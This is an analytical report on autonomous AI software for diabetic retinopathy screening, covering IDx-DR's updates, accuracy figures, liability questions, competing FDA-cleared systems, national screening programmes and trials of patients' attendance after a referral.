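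In June 2022, the FDA cleared version 2.3, which had a new algorithm for judging image quality. The company tested it on stored photographs from the 2017 trial. Of the 892 people who had completed that trial, 850 had both available photographs and a usable reference grade. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives these results:

| Measure | Version in the trial | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Result from the first photographs, without drops | 533 of 850 (62.7%) | 552 of 850 (64.9%) |
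| Result from the final photographs | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Sensitivity if every missing result counts as wrong | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

The new version accepted slightly more of the first photographs but slightly fewer of the final ones. The second comparison is probably biased against the new version, because operators in the trial stopped as soon as the old version accepted a patient's photographs. If the new version had rejected those photographs, the operator could have tried again, but stored photographs cannot show whether another attempt would have worked.

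Sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the company listed no change to how the software diagnoses disease. The figures are good evidence that the new quality check did not greatly reduce either one, but the differences are far too small to show an improvement.

The 2022 filing also casts doubt on a figure in the trial paper, which reported that 10 of the 33 people without a result had mtmDR. In the filing, the number is 5 of 31. The two people missing from the later count cannot account for a difference of five, and the company did not explain it. If the lower number is right, patients without a result were no more likely to have mtmDR than the others in the trial. But the later, larger German comparison found the disease more often among patients whose tests had failed.

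Reusing old trial data saves a company from recruiting hundreds of new patients for each update. But if the company tries many versions on the same 850 people and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck. Abramoff and colleagues warn that this risk grows with each reuse. They recommend that an independent party hold the data and record every use, and they suggest adding new patients when the company wants to extend the test to a different group. For very small updates, the company may be able to show that no result changes.

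Version 2.3 has the same authorised use as the original and works with the same camera. It was still the latest version of IDx-DR on Innolitics' list in August 2026.

### What the label leaves to people

The label makes the clinic responsible for acting on every result. The clinic must refer patients who test positive and retest or refer those who get no result. A physician should review the results and advise patients about referral. The clinic should strongly encourage patients who test negative to be tested again, and the 2021 and 2022 filings set the interval at 12 months. Patients still need an eye care provider to check for glaucoma.

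A physician who reviews the result can notice that a patient should not have had the test, because of blurred vision or an existing diagnosis of retinopathy, and can make sure that someone arranges the referral. But most primary care physicians have no training in grading retinal photographs, and the label does not require them to look at the pictures, so their review is not a second diagnosis. If the software misses a small hemorrhage in an otherwise suitable patient, the physician will almost certainly not find it.

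The regulation requires a warning that the product gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care. The FDA can make the company print this warning, but it does not supervise the conversation in the clinic, so a busy clinic may tell a patient the test was clear without mentioning next year's test.

### Are missed cases tolerable?

The FDA concluded that the benefits of IDx-DR outweighed its risks. It expected the test to reach more people and find disease early enough to treat, and it considered the risk of false negatives low because the software was accurate. It also reasoned that a later test could find cases the software missed, because retinopathy progresses slowly, and that some of these patients would have a full examination anyway, because the label includes advice to keep seeing their eye doctor as usual.

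The trial partly supports the point about slow progression, since nearly all the people the software missed were at the lowest level that counts as mtmDR. However, the evidence that it is safe to wait between examinations comes mainly from people with no retinopathy, and a patient with missed mtmDR is already past that stage. The software can also miss macular edema, which may affect sight sooner.

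A second test helps only if the patient returns and the software detects the disease it missed the first time. Suppose the software misses 13 of 100 people with mtmDR. If all 13 return a year later with disease that has become easier to see, and the software detects it at its usual rate of 87%, about 2 remain undetected. If only half return, about 7 remain undetected. If the disease has not changed, the software will probably give the same result, and nearly all 13 will remain undetected however many return. The trial could not show which of these cases is most realistic, because it tested each participant at only one visit.

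Eye doctors are a weaker safeguard, because about half of patients with diabetes skip the yearly visit, as the FDA's Malvina Eydelman noted in a statement quoted by Retinal Physician. The patients who gain most from a test in primary care are therefore the least likely to have the eye examination that would correct its mistakes.

The FDA's conclusion is easier to defend if the alternative is no examination at all. Abramoff and colleagues propose a measure called population achieved sensitivity, the share of all cases in a population that a test finds. If people who skip the test have the disease as often as those who take it, the formula is simple:

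population achieved sensitivity = sensitivity × share of people tested

In their example, a test with 85% sensitivity that reaches 15% of patients finds only 13% of cases (0.85 × 0.15). The share is lower if the disease is more common among people who skip the test. By the same formula, a test with 95% sensitivity that reaches 40% of patients finds 38% of cases. A test with only 87% sensitivity finds more cases, 48%, if it reaches 55% of patients.

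This is a strong argument for offering the test to people who would otherwise have none. But the formula covers a single round of testing, so it does not show that missed cases will be caught later. Return rates may be better than for eye examinations, because a test during a primary care visit is easier to repeat than a trip to a specialist, but the FDA did not require the company to measure them. The argument also assumes that a negative result does no harm, which is untrue if the result persuades someone to cancel an eye appointment they would have kept.

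### Who is responsible for a wrong result

The developers of IDx-DR made liability part of their definition of autonomy. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous system as one that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, by Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021), states that Digital Diagnostics "assumes liability for the performance of the AI". Two of the latter paper's three authors were shareholders in the company, which gave them some authority on its position but also an interest in reassuring physicians.

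The reasoning is that a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs should not carry full liability for a diagnosis based on them. In their paper with FDA staff, Abramoff and colleagues apply this principle only to harm from the diagnostic output when the clinic uses the system properly and according to its label. The clinic remains responsible for using and maintaining the system correctly. If the clinic tests a patient who should have gone straight to a specialist, or fails to refer someone after a positive result, the company could reasonably argue that the clinic was at fault.

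It is also unclear what liability for "performance" means for one patient. Abramoff and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to call a single decision in a chronic disease right or wrong, and that liability should focus on results across a population. But the company reports that the software misses about 13% of cases, so a patient may lose sight after a false negative even though the software performed as promised. The detailed grading used in the trial would rarely be available for that patient, so a court might have to rely on the opinion of one or more physicians instead.

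The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' organisation, supports the developers' position on liability. Its policy, first adopted in 2019 and reprinted in Gold's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), states that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. Under the policy, developers "must accept this liability", carry suitable insurance and include the commitment in their agreements with users. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava say the AMA now requires this, but the association cannot impose legal duties on a company.

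The AMA's other policies fit IDx-DR less well. A 2024 policy calls for a qualified human in the loop of medical decisions "with few exceptions" and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Most primary care physicians could not grade the photographs themselves, so IDx-DR would have to be one of the exceptions. In June 2026, the association went further and adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the new policies extend to diagnostic tools, which should work at the direction of the treating physician. A test that a physician orders might meet that condition, but the general principle is hard to reconcile with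 a diagnosis that no physician makes.

State rules on medical records may also give a physician a role again. In 2021, Abramoff and colleagues noted that state medical boards did not give an autonomous system's report the same legal status as a physician's notes. The FDA accepted the report as a valid diagnostic record, but it did not count as a medical record unless a physician signed it. A physician who signed it could appear responsible for a diagnosis they had no means of checking.

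Courts have given little guidance on liability for AI. In 2024, the American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* predicted that courts would settle most questions about it. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a 2023 systematic review, found no consensus on liability, and *Behind the mask* reports that American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to developers of healthcare AI. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a missed diagnosis by IDx-DR. In March 2026, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* still left open whether the primary care clinician, the developer or the ophthalmologist who never saw the patient would be liable.

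*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) sets out several ways a court might decide. It could treat the software as a defective product and hold the manufacturer liable, or treat it like a member of staff and hold the clinic liable. It could also find that a healthcare provider's duty of care can never pass to a machine. In either of the last two cases, a patient could win a claim against the clinic despite the company's promise, and the clinic would then have to recover the money from the company under their contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes such contracts as exceptional, since most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with physicians.

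## Later systems and national programmes

For a little over two years, IDx-DR was the only product in the category the FDA had created for it. Three other companies now sell systems that report mtmDR without a physician reading the photographs. The FDA cleared the first in August 2020 and the latest in July 2026. Screening programmes in Britain and Thailand have divided the work between software and people differently, and Scotland was using automated grading seven years before the FDA authorised IDx-DR.

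### EyeArt

The Californian company Eyenuk began its trial of EyeArt in April 2017, three months after the IDx-DR trial started. According to the FDA's 2020 summary, which Innolitics reproduces, Eyenuk designed the trial to support a De Novo request because no comparable product existed yet. By the time Eyenuk applied, IDx-DR was on the market and could serve as the predicate for EyeArt.

EyeArt uses four photographs, two of each eye, as IDx-DR does, but it reports separately for each eye whether it has detected mtmDR and whether it has detected vision-threatening retinopathy. A clinic could use the second result to decide which patients need an appointment soonest.

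*Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) reports that 942 people consented at 15 primary care and eye care sites and 893 completed the study. From undilated photographs, the software detected 95.5% of eyes with mtmDR and gave a correct negative result for 85.0% of eyes without it. For vision-threatening retinopathy, sensitivity was 95.1% and specificity was 89.0%. The software could analyse 87.4% of eyes without dilation, and 97.4% once staff had dilated the pupils of patients whose first photographs failed.

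The FDA's review used only 655 of these people. It left out 122 from retina clinics, 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, 24 who were under 22, and 45 who failed the entry criteria or did not finish. The remaining group was more like the patients who would have the test, but only 380 of them came from primary care. The sites enrolled 45 of those 380 during the period when they took patients strictly in order, without favouring people at higher risk. EyeArt found all 11 diseased eyes in that group.

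Across the 655 people, sensitivity for mtmDR was 94.4% and specificity 86.3%. EyeArt's positive results for vision-threatening retinopathy were less reliable, as only 38 of the 125 eyes it flagged (30%) had the condition. Some of the other 87 probably had moderate disease and needed a referral anyway, but a clinic that treated every flag as urgent would be wrong in most cases. Negative results were much more reliable, and only 3 of the 1,105 eyes that tested negative had vision-threatening disease.

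The detailed counts also raise a concern about image quality. In one group of 190 patients from ophthalmology practices, the reading centre could not grade 12 eyes, even from professional photographs taken through dilated pupils. EyeArt gave a result for 9 of the 12, and 8 of those results were negative. The accuracy figures exclude these eyes, so nobody knows how many of the negative results were correct.

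*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that an ophthalmologist also examined participants' dilated eyes at 10 of the 15 sites. According to the review *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care*, which covers 521 of these patients, the software had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for mtmDR, compared with 27% and 99% for the ophthalmologists. The ophthalmologists' sensitivity was even lower than in the earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. This may be because a doctor who sees a single small hemorrhage does not consider it worth recording as moderate disease, although the review notes that a few ophthalmologists also missed vision-threatening cases.

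In June 2023, the FDA cleared EyeArt 2.2.0, which has a new quality check, gives operators feedback while they take photographs, and works with the Topcon NW400, the camera that IDx-DR uses. According to the FDA's summary (2023), when Eyenuk ran the new version on the photographs from the original trial, the share of eyes with a result, after drops where needed, rose from 97.3% to 99.1%, with almost no change in accuracy. The 2020 version was authorised for people with no earlier diagnosis of *more than mild* retinopathy, but the 2023 version, like IDx-DR, excludes anyone already diagnosed with retinopathy of any severity.

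### AEYE-DS

AEYE-DS, from the New York company AEYE Health, needs only one photograph of each eye, centred on the macula. The FDA cleared it for the Topcon tabletop camera on 10 November 2022 and for a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora, on 23 April 2024, according to RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II*. The trials behind both clearances did not appear in full until August 2026, when *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three studies. AEYE Health staff and a regulatory consultancy contributed to the paper.

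The first study, AEYE-1, screened 531 people at seven American sites and one in Israel with the tabletop camera. AEYE-2 also photographed the eyes of 317 of these people with the handheld camera. AEYE-3 screened 365 new people with the handheld camera at five American sites. The paper's title refers to "over 1,200 patients", but this counts the 317 twice, and the three studies included about 900 people.

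In the AEYE-DS studies, as in the IDx-DR trial, newly trained operators had three attempts at imaging without dilating drops and three more with them. With the tabletop camera, sensitivity was 93.0% and specificity was 91.4%. With the handheld camera, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 94% in one study, and 93% and 89% in the other. In all three studies, the software detected everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above.

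With one photograph per eye, a patient needs only two acceptable pictures instead of four. About 88% of people in AEYE-1 avoided dilating drops, compared with 76% of those who got a result in the IDx-DR trial. But a single picture covers less of the retina, and damage on the far side of the optic disc may fall outside it. The reference photographs covered a much wider area, so the trials would have counted such cases as misses. The high sensitivity therefore suggests that most people with mtmDR have some visible damage near the macula.

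Dvey-Aharon and colleagues argue that AEYE-DS is more accurate than IDx-DR on the same camera. The evidence is weak because AEYE-1 included few people with the disease. The published percentages correspond to 53 cases detected out of 57. Three more misses would have lowered the software's sensitivity to 87.7%, almost the same as IDx-DR's. The confidence intervals also overlap widely (83% to 97% for AEYE-DS and 82% to 91% for IDx-DR).

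The paper also overstates its case against dilating drops. It claims that only eye care providers can give them, which would make IDx-DR impractical for the quarter of patients who need them. But newly trained staff in primary care clinics gave the drops in the IDx-DR trial, and AEYE-DS's own procedure calls for drops after three failed attempts. The advantage of AEYE-DS is that fewer patients need them.

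The reported imageability of more than 99% for AEYE-DS appears to leave out 51 of the 517 people in the AEYE-1 study's baseline data. The published percentage and its confidence interval fit 462 results from 466 people. The other 51 may have left early or lacked a reference grade, so the software did not necessarily fail on them. Of the 517 people, 89% ended the study with both a result and a reference grade, compared with 91% (819 of 900) of those enrolled in the IDx-DR trial. On this broader count, AEYE-DS has no advantage, even though its imageability is three percentage points higher.

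A handheld camera is cheaper and smaller than a tabletop one, but its results may depend more on the operator. When different operators photographed the same people, AEYE-DS gave the same result 97.7% of the time with the tabletop camera and 95.1% with the handheld one. These tests included only 22 and 21 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Other handheld systems have been less accurate. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82% for autonomous software with the RetinaVue 700, from a 2024 study led by Abràmoff.

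### iPredict-DR

The FDA cleared no new system of this kind in 2025. The latest lists show only one clearance in 2026, for iPredict-DR, made by the New York company iHealthScreen. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application in November 2025 and cleared the system on 2 July 2026.

The system uses two photographs of each eye from another tabletop camera, the iCare DRSplus. The FDA (2026) describes a trial that used only undilated photographs. If the quality is too poor, the software gives feedback so that the operator can try again, and it recommends a referral if the photographs are still inadequate. The clinic doesn't have to use dilating drops, but a patient who might only have needed them is sent to a specialist.

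Of 922 people enrolled, 886 completed the procedures and 871 were in the main analysis. The software detected mtmDR in 184 of the 215 people the analysis counted as having it (85.6%) and gave a negative result for 602 of the other 656 (91.8%). Eight years after authorising IDx-DR, the FDA cleared a system with about the same accuracy, which is all the 510(k) route requires.

Some of the 31 apparent misses may not be real. If the reading centre could not grade a person's photographs, the analysis counted that person as having mtmDR, so a negative result from the software counted as a miss even if the person did not have it. The FDA mentions this rule in support of its decision but does not say in its summary how many people the rule affected.

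A related rule inflated the system's imageability of 99.1% (863 of 871). The analysis left out anyone whose photographs neither the reading centre nor the software could grade, and these are the people most likely to fail the test in a clinic. If all 15 people who completed the procedures but were not analysed belonged to this group, imageability would be 97.4%.

The summary also lists ETDRS level 20 under both the healthy and the diseased definitions, presumably by mistake. The software gave no result for eight people, but the accuracy figures include all 871, so the company must have counted those eight as positive or negative. Neither problem is likely to change the accuracy much.

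In a precision study of 50 people, iPredict-DR gave the same result for 94.7% of repeated tests by one operator. When three operators photographed the same eyes, all three results agreed 91% of the time. IDx-DR's agreement was higher in its precision study, but that study compared results for whole patients, while the iPredict-DR study compared them for single eyes.

### Why the systems cannot be ranked

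The table shows the main results for mtmDR from the trials that supported each clearance. The counts for AEYE-DS are calculated from published percentages and confidence intervals.

| System and clearance | Camera | Images per eye | Dilating drops | Output | Sensitivity | Specificity | Imageability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, April 2018 | Topcon NW400 | 2 | After three failed attempts | mtmDR, per patient | 87.4% (173/198 people) | 89.5% (556/621) | 96.1% (819/852 people with a reference grade) |
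| EyeArt 2.1.0, August 2020 | Canon CR-2 AF or Plus AF | 2 | If the first result is ungradable | mtmDR and vision-threatening, per eye | 94.4% (168/178 eyes) | 86.3% (922/1,068) | 97.3% (1,246/1,281 eyes with a reference grade) |
| AEYE-DS, November 2022 | Topcon NW400 | 1 | After three failed attempts | mtmDR, per patient | 93.0% (53/57 people) | 91.4% (370/405) | 99.1% (462/466 people) |
| EyeArt 2.2.0, June 2023 | Topcon NW400 added | 2 | As needed | mtmDR and vision-threatening, per eye | 94.4% (68/72 eyes) | 91.1% (226/248) | 98.9% of participants |
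| AEYE-DS, April 2024 (AEYE-3) | Optomed Aurora, handheld | 1 | After three failed attempts | mtmDR, per patient | 93% | 89% | 99% of about 335 people |
| iPredict-DR, July 2026 | iCare DRSplus | 2 | None in the trial | mtmDR, per eye, combined for the patient | 85.6% (184/215 people) | 91.8% (602/656) | 99.1% (863/871 people) |

The figures in a column can't be ranked directly, because EyeArt's are per eye and most of the others are per person. This difference matters most for specificity. EyeArt 2.1.0 wrongly flagged 13.7% of healthy eyes, and a person with two healthy eyes gets a false alarm if the software flags either one. About 14% of healthy people would get a false alarm if the errors always affected both eyes of the same person, and about 27% would if they never did. The specificity per person is therefore between 73% and 86%, and only the upper end of that range is close to the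 other systems' figures.

The reference standards also differ, although all the companies used wide photographs taken through dilated pupils and the ETDRS scale. In EyeArt's first trial, two graders assessed each patient and a third settled serious disagreements, while in the trials of IDx-DR, AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR, three graders voted. Eyenuk left ungradable eyes out of its accuracy figures, and iHealthScreen counted them as diseased. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues had readers diagnose patients both with and without OCT scans, but they report one set of accuracy figures without saying which diagnosis it uses.

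The patients also differed between trials. Participants averaged 63 years old in the iPredict-DR trial and 55 in AEYE-1, and older eyes are harder to photograph. In the full EyeArt trial, 23% of people had type 1 diabetes, compared with 5% in AEYE-1. About 25% of people in the iPredict-DR analysis counted as having mtmDR, twice the share in AEYE-1.

The camera can affect results even when the patients, graders and software are the same. In the EyeArt 2.2.0 study, staff photographed the same 171 people with both a Canon and a Topcon camera. Specificity was 86.4% with the Canon and 91.1% with the Topcon, a difference about as large as most of those between systems in the table. In a pilot study in Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, researchers had to drop 25 of 153 participants because EyeArt could not analyse images from the hospital's widefield camera.

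Ranking the systems fairly would require testing them all on the same patients, with one reading centre grading everyone. The trials so far indicate only that several companies have built systems that detect most cases of mtmDR, and that the newer systems need dilating drops less often.

Harm reports add little to the comparison. A page in the FDA's *TPLC* database, from before iPredict-DR's clearance, lists only one report for the whole category, a 2025 report of raised eye pressure and glaucoma. Dilating drops can cause these in rare cases, but the page does not identify the product or the cause. It lists no reports of missed retinopathy, but this is weak evidence of safety because such cases easily go unnoticed.

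### Thailand

*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The software produced a referral decision during the visit, and retina specialists read the images afterwards as a safety check. For vision-threatening retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, a specificity of 95.4% and an overall accuracy of 94.7%.

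Those three figures are consistent only if roughly one patient in six had vision-threatening disease, a much higher share than in the American trials. At that rate, among 1,000 patients the software would miss about 15 of 170 cases and wrongly flag about 38 other patients. The over-reading gives specialists a chance to find the 15 missed cases and call those patients back, whereas with IDx-DR nobody would look at their photographs again.

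With this arrangement, patients hear the result before they go home, as with an autonomous test, and a doctor can still correct it, as with remote reading. But it saves little specialist time, and patients whom the software wrongly clears may be hard to reach once they have left. Zhang and colleagues also note that performance depended on each site's workflow, infrastructure and capacity to take referrals. Khan and Malik (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, report that immediate feedback on image quality reduced the share of photographs that the software could not grade.

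It is cheaper for specialists to review only the images that the software flags or cannot grade. Zhang and colleagues describe one health system where this combination reached a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. The specialists can remove false alarms, which helps explain the high specificity, but they cannot catch disease that the software misses in images it grades as negative, because they never see those images.

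### England

England's national programme invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over for regular photographs, two of each eye, the same number that IDx-DR uses. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) describes how trained graders read them. A primary grader looks at every set. A second grader then checks every set with signs of disease or poor quality, and 10% of those that the primary grader considered clear. If the two disagree, a third grader decides.

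In 2019, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, received a proposal to bring software into this process. In 2021, a review for the committee concluded that some systems were safe enough and better value than the existing arrangement, but called for more work on the social and ethical questions. One option is for software to replace the primary grader. People would then read every positive result and 10% of the negative ones. The other 90% of patients with negative results would go back to routine screening without anyone having looked at their photographs.

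For those patients, the English proposal would be just as autonomous as IDx-DR. The 10% sample could show that the software was missing too much disease overall, but it would catch only about one in ten individual misses. England already accepts a similar risk with human graders, since 90% of the images that a primary grader considers clear are not checked again. But a miss could go undetected for longer in England than in the United States, because since October 2023 people in England with two clear results in a row have waited two years for their next test, while IDx-DR's labelling specifies 12 months.

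People would be more involved in assessing positive results than with IDx-DR, because graders would check the photographs before anyone went to hospital. Macdonald and colleagues therefore consider specificity less important for software used before human grading, although false alarms still take up graders' time. They also warn of anchoring, in which knowing the software's result draws a grader towards it. Hiding the result from graders would be a simple way to prevent this.

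Researchers have tested three products on images from the English programme. Khan and Malik report that EyeArt detected 99.6% of proliferative retinopathy cases and the Portuguese system Retmarker 97.9%. They also cite a study of more than 30,000 English images in which software could have cut the human workload by over half. *Rerouting Eye Care* (Poschkamp, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the English programme was still validating software to filter out images without disease in May 2026.

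### Scotland, and the claim to be first

Scotland's programme has used automated grading since 2011. Its software follows rules written by people, whereas newer systems learn from examples. *Rerouting Eye Care* names the software as iGradingM and describes it as the same kind of first-line grading that England is now testing.

Since 2011, Scottish patients whose images iGradingM considers healthy have probably returned to routine screening without a person checking those images, though this is a little less certain. *Rerouting Eye Care* is inconsistent on this point. It describes the English system as a filter that excludes images with "no disease" and likens the Scottish one to it, but it also puts both in a category where a human sees every case. Macdonald and colleagues write that such filters normally return patients without signs of disease to routine screening, while graders check the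 rest. A first-line system that passed every image to a grader would also save very little work.

Portugal and Singapore have both contributed to automated grading. Retmarker's maker is Portuguese, and researchers used data from Singapore's national programme to develop a system with a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 91.6%, according to Khan and Malik. These contributions do not show that either country relies on automated grading or sends patients home without a person reading their photographs. In Germany, software has almost no role in routine screening, and the newer services in shops have a person review every case.

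The Scottish programme undermines the broad claim that nobody before 2018 had relied on software to clear a patient, but not the narrower claim by Abràmoff and colleagues that IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised. Screening without a physician was not new either, since trained graders who are not doctors already read the photographs in Britain.

IDx-DR still differed from the Scottish system in how it handled patients with signs of disease. In a programme that uses software as a filter, a grader reads those patients' photographs and decides whether they need to go to hospital. With IDx-DR, the clinic refers them on the software's result alone, and the specialist who examines their eyes is the first person to assess the disease.

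## What happens after the result

A positive result from IDx-DR helps a patient only if the patient then sees an eye specialist and keeps up with any treatment. In three randomised trials, 36% to 64% of people who needed a specialist and got their result on the day of the test went to see one. People who got their result later were less likely to go. None of these trials measured whether the test saved anyone's sight.

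### Who tells the patient, who books and who checks

After a positive result, somebody has to explain it to the patient, book a specialist appointment, and check later that the patient went. Under IDx-DR's label, a physician should advise the patient about referral. Clinics organise the booking and follow-up in different ways. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviews six studies of attendance. In one American clinic, staff phoned patients within two weeks to book the appointment. A programme in Thailand sent automatic text reminders a few days before the appointment.

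Checking whether a patient saw an eye doctor is difficult because the patient may go to one outside the health system that did the test. The clinic then has no record of the visit unless someone sends one.

After a negative result, the clinic has to remember to offer the test again a year later. Patients whose test gave no usable result may be harder to persuade to see a specialist than patients with a positive result, because nobody can tell them they have a disease.

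### Why a same-visit result might help

With remote reading, staff usually have to reach patients at home and persuade them to give up part of another day for a problem they can't feel. If the software reports during the visit, staff can explain the result in person and book a follow-up appointment before the patient leaves. According to Fierce Biotech, researchers in Rwanda pointed out that patients can see a picture of their own retina, and that some can visit an ophthalmologist the same day.

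Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, describe why this could matter in a poorer country. Tanzania has no widely available postal service, and many older and poorer patients have little or no access to a phone. In an earlier programme there, only 42% of people referred for possible sight-threatening disease went to the eye hospital. Interviews with 300 patients suggested that people were more likely to go if they understood that retinopathy was treatable and knew where the hospital was. Staff can explain both in a short conversation.

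A human reader could also give the result during the visit, as Leigh and colleagues acknowledge, but software can do this in clinics that have no reader on hand.

### ACCESS: young people in Baltimore

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial of IDx-DR. The trial enrolled 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, at two sites of a Johns Hopkins diabetes centre and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the test on the spot, without dilating drops. The other group got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered, and a handout on how to arrange it.

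The software made its diagnoses autonomously. However, the FDA had authorised it only for people aged 22 or over, so a retina specialist also read every image to make sure no disease was missed.

All 81 people in the first group completed the test and got a result. In the second group, 18 of 82 (22%) had an eye examination within six months. Much of this gap comes from the design, since the first group had the test during a visit they were already making. That convenience is also the main practical argument for the test. The 22% may slightly understate how well ordinary referral works, because people could join more than six months after their last examination, so some were not due for another until late in the trial.

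In the trial, the software reported disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this second result with 22% in the other group, but that figure counts the same 18 people as before, who had gone for a routine examination and did not have retinopathy. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many young people would see a specialist after an abnormal result from another kind of test.

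Of the 81 people in the IDx-DR group, 16 (20%) saw an eye care provider after a positive test, and 18 of the 82 people in the other group (22%) did so after an ordinary referral. IDx-DR did not send more people to eye doctors, but the software had flagged those who went, while those who went in the other group did not have the disease.

Many of the flagged people were probably healthy too. Measured against the retina specialist's reading, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, or about 10 true cases and 15 false alarms. So at least 6 of the 16 people who went must have had a false alarm.

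The survey after the test suggests that some people did not take in their result. About 66 of the 80 respondents agreed that their eyes were healthy, but only 56 people had tested negative, so at least 10 people with an abnormal result must have agreed too. Given the number of false alarms, some of them were right, but they could not have known that from the test.

### Rwanda: the same result, sooner or later

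A trial in Rwanda gives a cleaner test of timing. In 2021, software called Cybersight AI flagged 275 of 823 patients at four facilities, and the researchers randomly assigned those flagged to two groups. One group received the software's result immediately. The other received a result by text message and phone three to five days later, after people had graded the photographs. Within 30 days of learning that they needed a referral, 70 of 136 people (51.5%) in the first group had attended it, compared with 55 of 139 (39.6%) in the second.

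Everyone in this comparison had already tested positive on the same software, so the two percentages measure the same behaviour. The difference between them only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and by a standard calculation the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points. The first group heard the news both sooner and in person at the clinic, so the trial cannot separate these two effects.

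Patients in the immediate group heard the Rwandan software's result without waiting for a person to grade their photographs. For them, the software was as autonomous as IDx-DR, although Wolf and colleagues call it assistive.

### Tanzania: attendance almost doubles

In the largest trial, researchers enrolled 2,378 people across 24 hospitals in northern Tanzania and assigned half of them to a test with immediate results. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the trial's findings on 13 October 2026 in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*.

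According to the plan Cleland and colleagues published, staff gave everyone dilating drops and took two photographs of each eye. In one group, software called SELENA+ graded the photographs, and a member of the screening team gave the patient the result and counselling straight away. In the other group, a trainee ophthalmologist at the referral hospital graded them, and patients got their results by phone, typically two to four weeks later. Staff used the same counselling script for both groups. The researchers call the new arrangement "AI-supported", but no clinician read the images before the patient received the software's result.

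The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports the main result, that 35.9% of people in the software group whose retinopathy needed referral attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the other group. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days in the software group and 36.9 days in the other group.

The eight-week limit began on the day of the test, so a patient who waited four weeks for the result had only four weeks left to attend. In Rwanda, the 30 days began when the patient heard the result. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks because a shorter limit could have favoured the software even more. The wait for results also accounts for much of the 26-day difference in how soon people attended.

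Accuracy may also have contributed. Under the trial's plan, experienced graders from the English screening programme decided who truly needed a referral, and patients with ungradable photographs were counted as needing one. If the trainee ophthalmologist missed someone's disease, that person had no reason to go to the hospital and would probably count as a non-attender. The result therefore combines the effects of detection, speed and in-person counselling.

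| Trial | Software | Comparison | Attended after immediate result | Attended in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | IDx-DR | Referral for a routine eye examination | 64% (16/25) | 22% (18/82) |
| Rwanda | Cybersight AI | Result after 3 to 5 days | 51.5% (70/136) | 39.6% (55/139) |
| Tanzania | SELENA+ | Result typically after 2 to 4 weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |

Even with an immediate result, almost two-thirds of the Tanzanian patients who needed a specialist did not see one within eight weeks. The country's health ministry has nevertheless committed to using AI diagnosis in several regions. That seems reasonable, since the existing arrangement did much worse.

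### Bangladesh: more patients per specialist hour

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of whether the autonomous IDx-DR test could save specialists' time. It took place in an eye clinic in Bangladesh where three specialists had more patients than they could see. The researchers randomised clinic days instead of individual patients. On all 105 days, eligible patients with diabetes had the test, but the clinic used the results on only 51. On those days, patients who tested negative went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, everyone saw one.

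On days when the clinic used the software's results, it completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on other days, an increase of 40%. Specialists themselves saw 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day (858 in 763 hours when the results were used and 920 in 819 hours when they were not). The whole increase came from 331 patients whose visits ended with the software's negative result.

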